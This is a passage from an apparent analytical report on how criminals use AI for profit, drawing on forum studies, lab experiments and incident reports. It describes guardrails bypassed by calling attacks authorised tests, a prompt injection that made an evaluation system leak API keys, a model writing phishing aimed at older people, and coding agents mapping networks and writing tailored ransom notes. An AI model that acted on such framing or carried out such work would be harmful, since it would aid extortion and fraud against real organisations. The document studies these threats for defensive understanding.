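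Forum studies also suggest measuring how well a guardrail works by tracking what criminals charge to get round it. In 2023, one seller asked $1 for a fake nude picture of a real woman, or $75 for 90. In early 2026, the image generator in Grok, the social network X's chatbot, let users with no special skill make sexualised pictures of real people, and abuse spread much more widely. A high price suggests that a guardrail is working, though the price also depends on how many people want the pictures and how many sellers compete.

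Account monitoring discourages some offenders too. The offenders Dupont and colleagues studied broadly agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic help the police, and one advised the others to treat every new chat as if an investigator had summoned them to the station. They also distrusted chatbots marketed to criminals, because the seller could be a police officer or could steal whatever customers typed in. Guardrails are less effective when a request looks innocent, since a fraudster can ask for a website or a script that sorts email without mentioning the fraud.

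### Spam, bots and romance fraud

AI caught on most in schemes where each item earns very little and the operators had already automated much of the work.

Search spam is the clearest case. Spammers fill websites with text, get them to rank well on Google and earn money from advertising. Language models made the text cheap to produce. One forum member's recipe has a model turn each entry in a public list of doctors into sentences. Google would treat a direct copy of the list as worthless, but this method produces hundreds of pages that look original. However, other people were doing the same, and Google had begun to answer searches with its own AI summaries, so fewer readers clicked through to any website. Spammers responded to lower earnings per page by making more pages, which made the glut worse. A common side business, selling e-books written mostly by ChatGPT, typically brought in no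 more than a few hundred dollars a week.

People who run fake social media accounts need them to look human. A language model can vary what the accounts post, but the operator still has to add pauses, build up activity slowly and hide that one person runs all the accounts. These skills were established before ChatGPT and remained the difficult part. Operators have also begun using their bots and websites to get chatbots to recommend particular products, since some chatbots draw heavily on sites such as Reddit.

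Romance fraudsters used AI both to talk to more victims and to be more convincing to a few. One person who sold content under an invented persona answered messages in a cloned voice, supplied photos with a customer's name in them as proof, and occasionally made live video calls with a false face. Hughes and colleagues did not find that AI had transformed the trade. Forum members complained that people had grown warier and that some potential victims now turned to chatbots for romance. One experienced member advised a man who was working with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more.

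Herley's model helps explain why cheaper tools brought so little profit. If AI halves the cost of pursuing each target, but wariness and competition also halve the share of people worth pursuing, the scammer earns about as much as before.

Fraud against companies barely appeared in CrimeBB, apart from discussions of news stories about cloned voices and faked video. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups handle it elsewhere. There is some support for this on the vetted forum Exploit, where Dupont and colleagues found an advertisement for an AI caller that would phone bank and cryptocurrency customers in several languages and persuade them to hand over security codes. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* reports that criminal use of AI is accelerating substantially from an early stage, particularly in financial crime.

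### Offenders' doubts

Dupont and colleagues use diffusion theory to interpret these conversations. The sociologist Everett Rogers developed the theory to explain how new ideas and tools spread. In his account, people hear about an innovation, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and then keep it or give it up. The first 2.5% to adopt are innovators who enjoy risk. The next 13.5% are respected early adopters, and most other people wait for their verdict. Adoption is faster when a tool has a clear advantage, fits what people already do, is easy to understand and try, and produces results that others can see.

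Criminal forums make it hard to see other people's results, because members who find something profitable have good reason to keep quiet and sellers have good reason to lie. Dupont and colleagues judged that in the first half of 2025 criminal use of AI was still at a stage of experimental curiosity, and that only a small core of innovators had real expertise. They did not count how many offenders used AI, so their placement of it on Rogers's adoption curve is an informed judgment.

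About 18% of the coded material expressed concerns about AI. Members said that it wrote unreliable code, filled the forums with worthless posts and left records that could identify them. One malware developer argued that AI produces code similar to the code it learned from, whereas malware has to look unlike anything a defender has seen. He then wondered whether he was just trying to protect his job. A year later, Sophos found the same worry about jobs among malware writers, according to *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026). Others were cynical about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can quickly find software flaws, and thought that company executives were overreacting to it.

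Forum members who were enthusiastic about AI had more ideas for using it in fraud than in malware. They discussed rehearsing scams on a chatbot that plays the victim, using AI to suggest arguments to call-centre staff during calls, and having an AI agent negotiate ransoms unsupervised. Administrators of the Exploit forum opened an AI section in March 2025 after members said they were falling behind.

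### AI coding becomes normal

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. They read 575 of these closely. The dataset grew by about 77,000 threads in seven months, after 98,000 in the previous three years. More people were probably talking about AI, though changes in what the archive collected could also have contributed.

From January 2026, forum members began using AI to write code on a large scale, mostly Anthropic's Claude. They used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and rarely for malware. Some used agents for dull administrative work and for running bots, uses that hardly anyone had discussed before. Operators also talked much more about phone farms, racks of real mobile phones that make automated accounts look like separate people. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful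 out of AI, and people with larger projects complained about code that had become hard to maintain.

Many of those who did finish a project couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues describe recurring threads in which someone announces a completed AI-assisted project and later complains that it earns nothing. Prices for software services were falling, freelance work was becoming scarce, and some members supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. Competition would be expected to have these effects when costs fall for everyone at once. Scammers also sold other members fake access to Claude.

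Hughes and colleagues also seem to have softened their conclusion in light of the new data. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that even complaining about the rise of the vibercriminal might overstate the disruption. They dropped that remark from the current version, which describes an "intensification and scaling" of crime-as-a-service. They still find no evidence, up to mid-2026, of major structural change on the hacking side of cybercrime.

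### What silence on the forums can prove

Much of this rests on what people did not post. Hughes and colleagues defend the inference by noting that when someone in these communities finds a useful technique, others normally soon sell it, rent it out or write guides to it, as happened with Zeus. AI is also fashionable, so anyone with a working method could gain customers and prestige by showing it. The researchers found a lively trade in chatbot accounts but no market for AI that sets up servers, manages botnets or cashes out stolen money, though they would have expected one by then.

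This argument works well for tools that beginners could use, because beginners would have to get them from somewhere, but less well for a gang with its own programmers, which could build an AI tool and never sell it. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members hold back their most valuable knowledge and that some posts come from security analysts posing as criminals.

Finding no market for AI tools on open forums is stronger evidence about beginners than about closed gangs, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is useful to beginners, and that open forums would show no market 20% of the time if it were useful and 90% of the time if it were not. Finding no market then lowers the chance that AI is useful to beginners from 50% to 18%. If closed gangs could hide a useful tool 80% of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, the same finding would lower the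 chance that AI is useful to them only from 50% to 47%.

People may also stop posting about a use of AI because it works. Threads about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the methods worked and no longer needed discussion. Talk about criminal chatbots declined too, and they attribute that decline to disappointment with the product. They had read the threads and had reasons for both conclusions, but a decline in posts is consistent with either explanation.

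The trade may also have moved. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the security company Halcyon looked at 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five underground markets, and found that posts mentioning AI tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February 2026. The starting number was low, and a few automated sellers could account for much of the rise. Most of the offers were for stolen accounts and jailbroken versions of ordinary AI services, starting at 10 cents for a ChatGPT account. Hughes and colleagues had already seen this kind of resale. Other offers were for fraud, including an AI call centre that works in 25 languages and adds background noise. But Palmer reports that sellers also claim to offer AI kits for acting inside networks they have broken into. If buyers come back for those kits, the argument from silence will no longer hold for intrusions. AI companies'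 reports already describe more capable criminal use than the forums do.

### "Don't panic"

Hughes and colleagues sum up their advice to industry, policymakers and police as "don't panic". In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, they say that a more urgent problem is the insecure AI products that businesses and ordinary people are starting to use, because even unskilled criminals could easily attack them. Daniel Thomas, one of the three authors, makes the same point in a University of Strathclyde statement.

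The first half of this advice has better support than the second. The forums suggest that AI had not turned large numbers of beginners into capable hackers by mid-2026. But up to the end of 2025, they contained almost no practical discussion of attacking companies' AI systems, beyond a few remarks about badly made websites. If a lack of evidence on the forums counts against the threat from beginners, it should also count somewhat against the threat to AI systems. The warning about insecure AI systems is a forecast based on how easy the targets look. The advice also doesn't cover state attackers or serious organised crime groups, which the study left out.

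From mid-2025, forum members talked with growing anxiety about losing legitimate programming work to AI. Experienced programmers who lost their jobs could make much better use of AI than the forums' many beginners, who can't do much with it. Hughes and colleagues also worry that layoffs could push such programmers towards fraud and hacking, and think this may end up being the most important way AI affects cybercrime.

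## What laboratory experiments show about cost and capability

Most people who post on crime forums would not get the best results out of AI, so their posts can't show what it makes possible. Experiments are better for that, because researchers can run the same attack ten times against a network they own, count how often it works and add up the cost. This gives them two parts of the profit condition: p, the chance of success, and the labour and computing part of c, the cost.

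Experiments show much less about R, the money an attacker keeps. A test ends once the technical part works, so nobody has to find a buyer for the data, persuade a company to pay or launder the proceeds. The researchers also don't risk prison, so their costs don't include expected punishment.

### Reading every victim's files

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tried to show how AI could raise R. A criminal who infects 100,000 home computers can't pay people to read the files on each one, so the criminal treats every victim the same way, usually by encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. Many victims probably have something they would pay more to keep private, and a language model could search their files for it.

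For test data, researchers mainly used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. In one test, they gave a model all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. The model correctly worked out from hints spread over many messages that one man was having an affair with a coworker. Other tests involved searching for passwords, incriminating phone calls, financial documents and software flaws.

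| Material | What the model found | Cost | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, searched for passwords | Over 600, against about 300 for older software | $60 to $100, against $1.50 | Raises R and c |
| Enron emails, searched for personal secrets | One affair | Several thousand dollars | Raises R and c |
| 680 Enron phone recordings | Three conversations that incriminated the company | Up to $15 | Raises R and c |
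| One million images from the web | 12 with real financial information | About $10,000 | Raises R and c |
| 200 little-used browser extensions | 19 real flaws, three of them serious | $270 | Lowers c |

The search for affairs shows why tailored blackmail was a poor business in 2025. If reading the emails cost $20 per employee, a blackmailer would have spent $3,000 to find one affair, and the potential victim might not pay. Nobody tested whether people would pay more to hide a secret than to recover their files, so the rise in R is an assumption. Enron was also notorious for fraud, so three incriminating calls out of 680 is probably a higher rate than at most companies.

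Language models also raised the share of people who are worth attacking (viable targets, in Herley's terms), because a thief no longer needs a separate tool for each language. The older password software found more than ten times as many passwords in English text as in its Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin translations, while the model's results varied by only about 6% between languages.

The browser extension experiment tested whether AI could make unpopular software worth attacking. An attacker who has to spend $1,000 looking for a flaw won't bother with a program that has a few hundred users. Each of the 200 extensions had fewer than 1,000. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions, and people checked all 54 by hand to find the 19 that were real. The cost was $90 per serious flaw, or at least nine cents per user, not counting the checking or the work of writing an exploit. Nine cents is close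 to Herley's old price for an infected computer. Carlini and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that such attacks would be profitable at the time.

In another test, a model took over a logged-in session on a bank's website and filled in a $500 transfer, using about $3 of computing. The bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients, which would have stopped a real thief. A thief who got past that check would still face the shortage of money mules.

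### Phishing studies

Phishing seems easier to test, since researchers can email people and count the clicks. Carlini and colleagues cited studies suggesting that language models wrote phishing emails about as well as human experts. More recently, researchers have studied what makes the emails work and whom they fool.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested phishing emails written by AI models on 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They had agreed to take part in a study of behaviour around emails, and each received one to three of the messages. Some clicked the link, which led to a page explaining the study. Meta AI wrote one of the successful emails without objecting, even though the request stated a malicious purpose.

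*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) has more data, but it records what participants said they would do, not real clicks. Participants judged AI-written messages with four levels of personal detail and said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses. This figure is not comparable with a real click rate, because people who know they are judging emails may be more suspicious than usual, or more willing to click when nothing is at stake.

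The most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness, on a 100-point scale, than the least personalised ones. Each extra level of personalisation raised the odds of choosing to open the link by about 28%. For someone with a 28% chance of opening the least personal message, the chance would rise to about 45% for the most personal one. Personal detail helps, but in this example the generic message already achieves more than half the success rate of the most personal one. A scammer who has to research each person by hand would therefore often do better sending generic emails to more people. If a model does the research for a few cents, the extra success is worth the expense.

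These results concern only the first of the steps that determine p. If the chance of a click rises from 28% to 45% and the later steps stay the same, the whole attack becomes at most 1.6 times as likely to succeed. Researchers can't easily test the later steps on people, and many don't test the first either. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used public social media data to write emails, measured how suspicious they looked to study participants, because sending the emails to their intended targets would have raised serious ethical concerns.

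### PromptLock

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ordinary ransomware contains finished code, but PromptLock contained written instructions for a language model, which then produced the code on the victim's computer. ESET (2025) said that it had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work, although the phrase "first known AI-powered ransomware" suggests that criminals were using it.

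PromptLock was a university project. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that a New York University team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, and that ESET found it there. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. On 3 September, ESET added a correction, which still describes the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That may be right as a description of the software, but PromptLock was not evidence that criminals had adopted AI ransomware.

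In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested their ransomware prototype on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller, using two models that anyone can download. The models had to find ten sensitive files, decide what to do with them and write a ransom note. On average they identified six or seven of the ten. The code they wrote for stealing files worked in 65% of runs, for encrypting them in 85% and for destroying them in 95%. The larger model often refused to extract the contents of private files. The smaller one refused less often but was bad at encryption, and followed the specified method correctly in only one of eight runs that otherwise worked. Some errors of this kind could make files permanently unrecoverable, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to sell the decryption key.

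A full run of the prototype would cost about $0.70 at a commercial model's prices, which Raz and colleagues argue would make small victims profitable. That price covers very little of an attack. The prototype starts on a computer the attacker has already infected, and it can't gain administrator rights, spread to other machines, negotiate or collect money. Buying access to a company network cost $439 on average in early 2026, over 600 times as much as the run. An affiliate also gets working ransomware from the gang's developers, so automating this step saves the affiliate very little.

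### AI agents in simulated networks

Attackers would gain more from automating the slow middle part of an intrusion, in which they work through the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well AI agents do this in cyber ranges, simulated networks that the agents attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

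In under two years, models went from completing a step or two of this task to sometimes finishing it. AISI tested seven models with a fixed amount of computing and found that GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Allowing ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get that gain. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. A later version finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for public download that month, and it finished once in ten attempts (CAISI, 2026).

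The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no defenders and its designers built in a route for the model to find. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no deliberate route. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

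The published costs for the range The Last Ones come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and those for the range Zero Energy come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Range | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | About $85 per run | Never finished |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | About $46 per run | Reached step 11 on average |
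| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | $1.19 per run | Did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Median of $429 per success | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Median of $168 per success | 12 of 12 |

The cost of a successful attack depends on both the price of each run and how often runs succeed. If an $85 run works one time in ten, each success costs $850 on average. DeepSeek's runs cost only $1.19 each, but buying more of them wouldn't help if the model always gets stuck. The Zero Energy results are striking because the runs were both reliable and cheap, and because the median cost fell by about 60% from one OpenAI model to the next. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the $50 figure in some news reports is for GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. A typical success took 15 hours.

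A real attacker would face several difficulties that these models didn't. AISI switched off the models' guardrails, and a mistake in its network setup gave the models better initial access than it intended. Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud services or real employees. However, AISI thinks that larger budgets or a human helper could improve the results.

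The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these gaps. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which used a different set of ranges, found that AI agents set off decoys and left warning signs when someone was defending the network. It concluded that the agents were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". That conclusion may be out of date, because the study predates the GPT-6 models. Zero Energy doesn't show whether newer agents are stealthier, because it didn't penalise them for activity that defenders could detect.

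Tests on real products give a more modest picture than Zero Energy does. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, some of them in widely used software, and its successful runs were much cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top category.

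AI agents also changed what beginners can do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people solve security puzzles by breaking into practice systems. In 2025, the harder puzzles were very difficult even for people with a technical background who had a chatbot and eight hours. With Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, people with no security expertise can now solve all of them in less than an hour. The agent does much of the repair work that the beginners on crime forums couldn't do. However, the puzzles always have a solution, while a beginner attacking a company can't be sure there is a way in.

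### How much the savings are worth

In 2025, it was reasonable to say that many AI attacks cost more than they would bring in. Carlini and colleagues said this about several of their own attacks, but added that prices would fall, and they have. On security tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later. If the cost of searching the Enron emails for secrets fell by the same factor, it would drop from $3,000 to about $67, or less than 50 cents per employee. This is only a rough guide because reading emails is a different task, but computing costs no longer look like much of an obstacle to tailored blackmail. It is still uncertain whether victims would pay.

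The cost of an AI intrusion is best compared with the cost of human labour. Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones, so an expert would presumably need more than 20 hours for it. At $10,000 a month, the most that Conti's coders were said to earn, 20 hours would cost about $1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 is nearly $1,100 less. That saving matters little to a gang that attacks large companies. If one victim in five pays $150,000, each intrusion is worth $30,000 on average, so the cost of human labour already gave the gang little reason to avoid those victims.

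The saving matters much more when the victims are small. Suppose an attacker buys access for $439, every intrusion works, and one victim in five pays. To break even, the attacker needs about $8,400 after laundering from each victim who pays when using the human expert, but only about $3,000 when using the AI agent. Many small businesses that were not worth attacking before could pay $3,000.

But c includes other costs, and AI doesn't reduce all of them. If expected punishment adds $500 to each attempt, as in the earlier example, the agent's break-even point rises from $3,000 to about $5,500. A person or software also has to negotiate a small sum with each victim and launder many small payments. As computing gets cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so further cuts in its price have less effect. Even if the agent cost nothing, the break-even point would fall only from $5,500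 to about $4,700.

Criminals also can't simply buy the performance AISI measured. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has guardrails, and OpenAI vets people who want broader access for security work. Models that anyone can download have no such protection once someone removes their training to refuse. AISI found that the best of these performed about as well as leading commercial models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap may not predict how quickly downloadable models will catch up with the big jumps of 2026. Kimi K3's single success on the easier range suggests they were still some way behind in July.

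The argument from cost is now weak for the technical parts of an attack but still fairly strong for the rest. Early signs suggest that cheaper tools are affecting real attacks. In September 2026, the expected surge in attacks had not appeared (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and attributed attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

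## Reported cases of AI in crime for profit

Experiments on testers' own networks show what AI agents can do. Evidence that criminals use these agents to attack other people's networks comes mainly from AI developers, which can examine how customers use their models, and from security firms, which investigate break-ins. Since August 2025, both have described criminals who had AI do much of the work of an intrusion.

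### How companies find misuse

Judging by Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), AI developers catch misuse in several ways. A North Korean hacking group opened two accounts, but automated checks banned them before anyone entered a prompt. The group had used internet addresses that other companies had already linked to it. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer through Clio, an automated tool that analyses how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing the code. Staff also look for misuse without waiting for an alert, which is apparently how they found an extortion campaign that may have hit 17 organisations. The company then began building a filter for similar activity. Each discovery makes similar crimes easier to catch, so a method nobody has noticed may go unreported for a long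 time.

An AI developer can follow an attack command by command while it runs through the developer's own model, but it can't see attacks that use other models on criminals' own computers, or ransom payments made elsewhere. Security firms see more of the damage than developers do, but less of how the attacker used AI. Some have recovered an attacker's chats with a coding assistant or found a criminal's publicly accessible server. Others have only the victim's computers and must infer from the commands whether a person or a model wrote them.

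Published cases are not a fair sample of crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel the company has found. Careless criminals are also more likely to get caught and written about. The reports can't show how common these crimes are, because a company could publish the same ten cases whether it had found ten or ten thousand.

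The publishers also have commercial interests. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), written for the security firm Gambit Security, concludes that companies need "a security stack that matches the AI speed". Anthropic reports that it found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. That may well be true, but it also promotes the models. But a developer has a reason to keep quiet about crimes committed with its product, which makes the basic facts of these cases more believable than the general lessons the company draws from them.

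### Extortion with Claude Code

In the August 2025 case, one criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, used Claude Code for data extortion. In a file of standing instructions for the agent, the criminal listed preferred methods and claimed that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to log in remotely, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

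Claude also worked on the extortion itself. It read victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few may have been higher. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation, selling its data and blackmailing individuals whose details were in the files. Carlini and colleagues had tested this kind of extortion on the Enron emails, but this criminal tried it on real victims. The criminal set the goals and methods, and would still have had to collect and launder the money.

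Anthropic gives no figure for payments. Coveware's clients pay 15% of the time when an attacker has only stolen data. If all 17 organisations received a demand and paid at that rate, two or three would have paid, bringing in between $150,000 and $1.5 million before laundering if none negotiated a lower ransom. That would be a lot for one person to make in a month, but the payment rate comes from other criminals' victims, and nobody knows whether a ransom note that quotes the victim's own accounts works better than an ordinary one.

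The same report describes a ransomware seller in Britain who apparently couldn't write encryption code or fix faults without Claude. The seller had advertised on dark web forums since at least January 2025, charging $400 for the basic program, $800 for a full kit and $1,200 for a tool that hides malware from antivirus software. The products seem to have been capable, but the report doesn't give the number of buyers.

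### ShinyHunters and the software suppliers

ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it. In 2026, Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. The groups used Claude mostly to break in quickly, understand unfamiliar systems and copy data in bulk.

One French-speaking affiliate, who went by frkoo among other names, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Another program collected email addresses from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and supplied stolen GitHub logins. frkoo gained access through these two sources in most of the confirmed breaches. No human team would read 1.8 million apps to find a few working keys, but once the software exists, searching another app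 takes very little effort. This is close to what Herley meant by a scalable attack.

Other affiliates broke into companies that supply software to many businesses, then used that access to take the customers' data as well. One breach exposed about 200 customer organisations, and another exposed thousands. One affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one may not need the password. In another case, an affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

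One of the affiliates' victims, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. The affiliates posted the data on a public website to press the company to pay. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, and claimed they could control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

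People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and handled the money. Frkoo sold card details through a shop whose web address imitated that of the French national police. Another affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the firms they were extorting. Anthropic doesn't report how much any of them received in ransom. The break-ins were fast, but the known ways of making money were extortion, resale and card fraud, which ShinyHunters could have used without AI.

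### A hotel-booking thief turns to AI companies

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal or group that used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one attack, it took about 26 gigabytes of data and wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it from either the victim or dark web buyers.

GTG-50020 then targeted AI companies. One company's automated system for evaluating AI models held API keys for several providers' services. (An API key is a code that lets a program use an online service at the key owner's expense.) GTG-50020 fed the system malicious instructions, and it revealed the keys. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from text that someone else has inserted.

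Anthropic says the group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using the same method with small adjustments. Parallel agents did the reconnaissance and tried the attacks, while a person decided which targets were in scope. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed. Anthropic gives no sum of money for this part of the case, though a stolen key can be resold.

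Hughes and colleagues had warned that poorly secured AI systems were the more immediate danger. There was little evidence for this on the forums, but this case is much better evidence. The group attacked 30 companies in four days, which suggests that it found the work easy to repeat, although only the first break-in clearly succeeded.

### Stolen keys and fake discounts

A thief can sell a stolen AI key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or hide behind it, since the activity appears to come from a paying customer. ShinyHunters affiliates took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The hacktivist in the same report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

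Attackers who steal computing power pay nothing for it, so higher AI prices would barely affect them. Theft also makes account monitoring less effective. A developer can easily ban a criminal's own account, but if the criminal is using a hospital's stolen key, the developer has to separate the criminal's requests from the hospital's before it can safely act.

Demand for cheap access to AI also attracts swindlers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also gave customers software that stole their Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. In this scheme, AI was more the product on offer than a tool for carrying out the crime. The report doesn't include the group's earnings, but some stolen ChatGPT accounts cost 10 cents, and at that price a reseller would need to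 sell 10,000 to make $1,000.

### Dating apps with AI personas

The largest scam in the 2026 report looks more like an ordinary business. GTG-15001, a China-based app studio, ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages, or about 94 per person. If a person could write 60 messages an hour for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 people working all 14 days to write that many.

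The studio also hired real people and mixed them into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. These workers persuaded suspicious users that the app was genuine by making live video calls and following users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. A smaller model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one.

In Herley's analysis, Nigerian scammers lost money on people who wrote back for weeks and never paid. The dating apps avoided this problem by charging for the conversation. Users had a message quota and bought coins to refill it, so a long chat earned money whether or not the user got suspicious. The studio needed no money mules or ransom negotiations to collect. The main threat came from Apple and Google, so the studio hid the deceptive parts of its apps during app store review. The studio's income is unknown.

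Criminals also use AI for smaller tasks in other frauds. Anthropic found one criminal who used Claude to sort the output of infostealers and build profiles of victims from the websites they visited. The operator of a shop for stolen cards used Claude Code to write software that switches between three card-checking services when one stops working. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that AI was most useful to people on the forums who already had a way of making money.

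### Aur0ra's division of labour

Aur0ra is a ransomware group that appeared in about April 2026. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports the security company Sophos's findings on how the group's attackers worked, based on records Sophos recovered from Cursor, an AI coding assistant. The attackers gave AI agents stolen logins, a target and an objective. The agents mapped the network, looked for passwords in shared folders, documents and backups, and moved from machine to machine with little further help. In some networks they gained control of the system that manages every user account. Three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

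People still broke in and deployed the ransomware themselves, while AI agents took over the slow work in between. In one attack, according to Black Hills Information Security, which responded to it, the attackers flooded employees with email, more than 900 messages in some cases, then phoned them as the "IT Helpdesk" and offered to fix the problem. Operators supervised the agents, and one told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something less likely to be detected. To get past guardrails, the attackers described the work as an authorised test, as GTG-2002 had done a year earlier.

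Gambit and CloudSEK, another security firm, investigated an Aur0ra affiliate whose server was publicly accessible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, Gambit found that the Cursor agent did not always achieve what the operator asked. CloudSEK (2026) examined the affiliate's whole record, and OODA Loop repeats a count by Reuters. The victim counts differ mostly because the investigators counted different things.

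| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in OODA Loop | Companies with confirmed breaches | At least 7 |
| Gambit, in Infosecurity Magazine | Victims of AI-assisted attacks, 8 April to 26 May | 10 |
| CloudSEK | Organisations that the affiliate got into, April to July | More than 20 |
| CloudSEK | Those that later appeared on the leak site | 4 |

The investigators also give different impressions of how much the affiliate needed AI. OODA Loop compares the chats to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call". CloudSEK describes a methodical operator with a private collection of custom tools, who used Cursor to plan attacks in the final weeks of the record. If CloudSEK is right, AI mainly made an already capable attacker faster.

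Aur0ra is one of the few AI-assisted cases with traces of income. Working with TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, CloudSEK found two confirmed ransom payments to the group and two more likely ones. A wallet address the affiliate gave one victim held 7 bitcoins. Aur0ra's payments were split in proportions from 21/79 to 46/54, whereas LockBit's administrators took a steady 20% or so. A human source told CloudSEK that the gang and its affiliates bargain over each ransom. CloudSEK doesn't link the payments to the intrusions in which the affiliate used AI, so they are evidence that Aur0ra's business works but don't establish how much AI contributed.

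Other attackers have used agents to prepare their tools. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company found about a dozen agents writing malware and testing it against three antivirus products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. The operator later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. Conti had paid people to run similar tests every few hours, but the people who did this work kept quitting out of boredom.

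### Guessing from the timing

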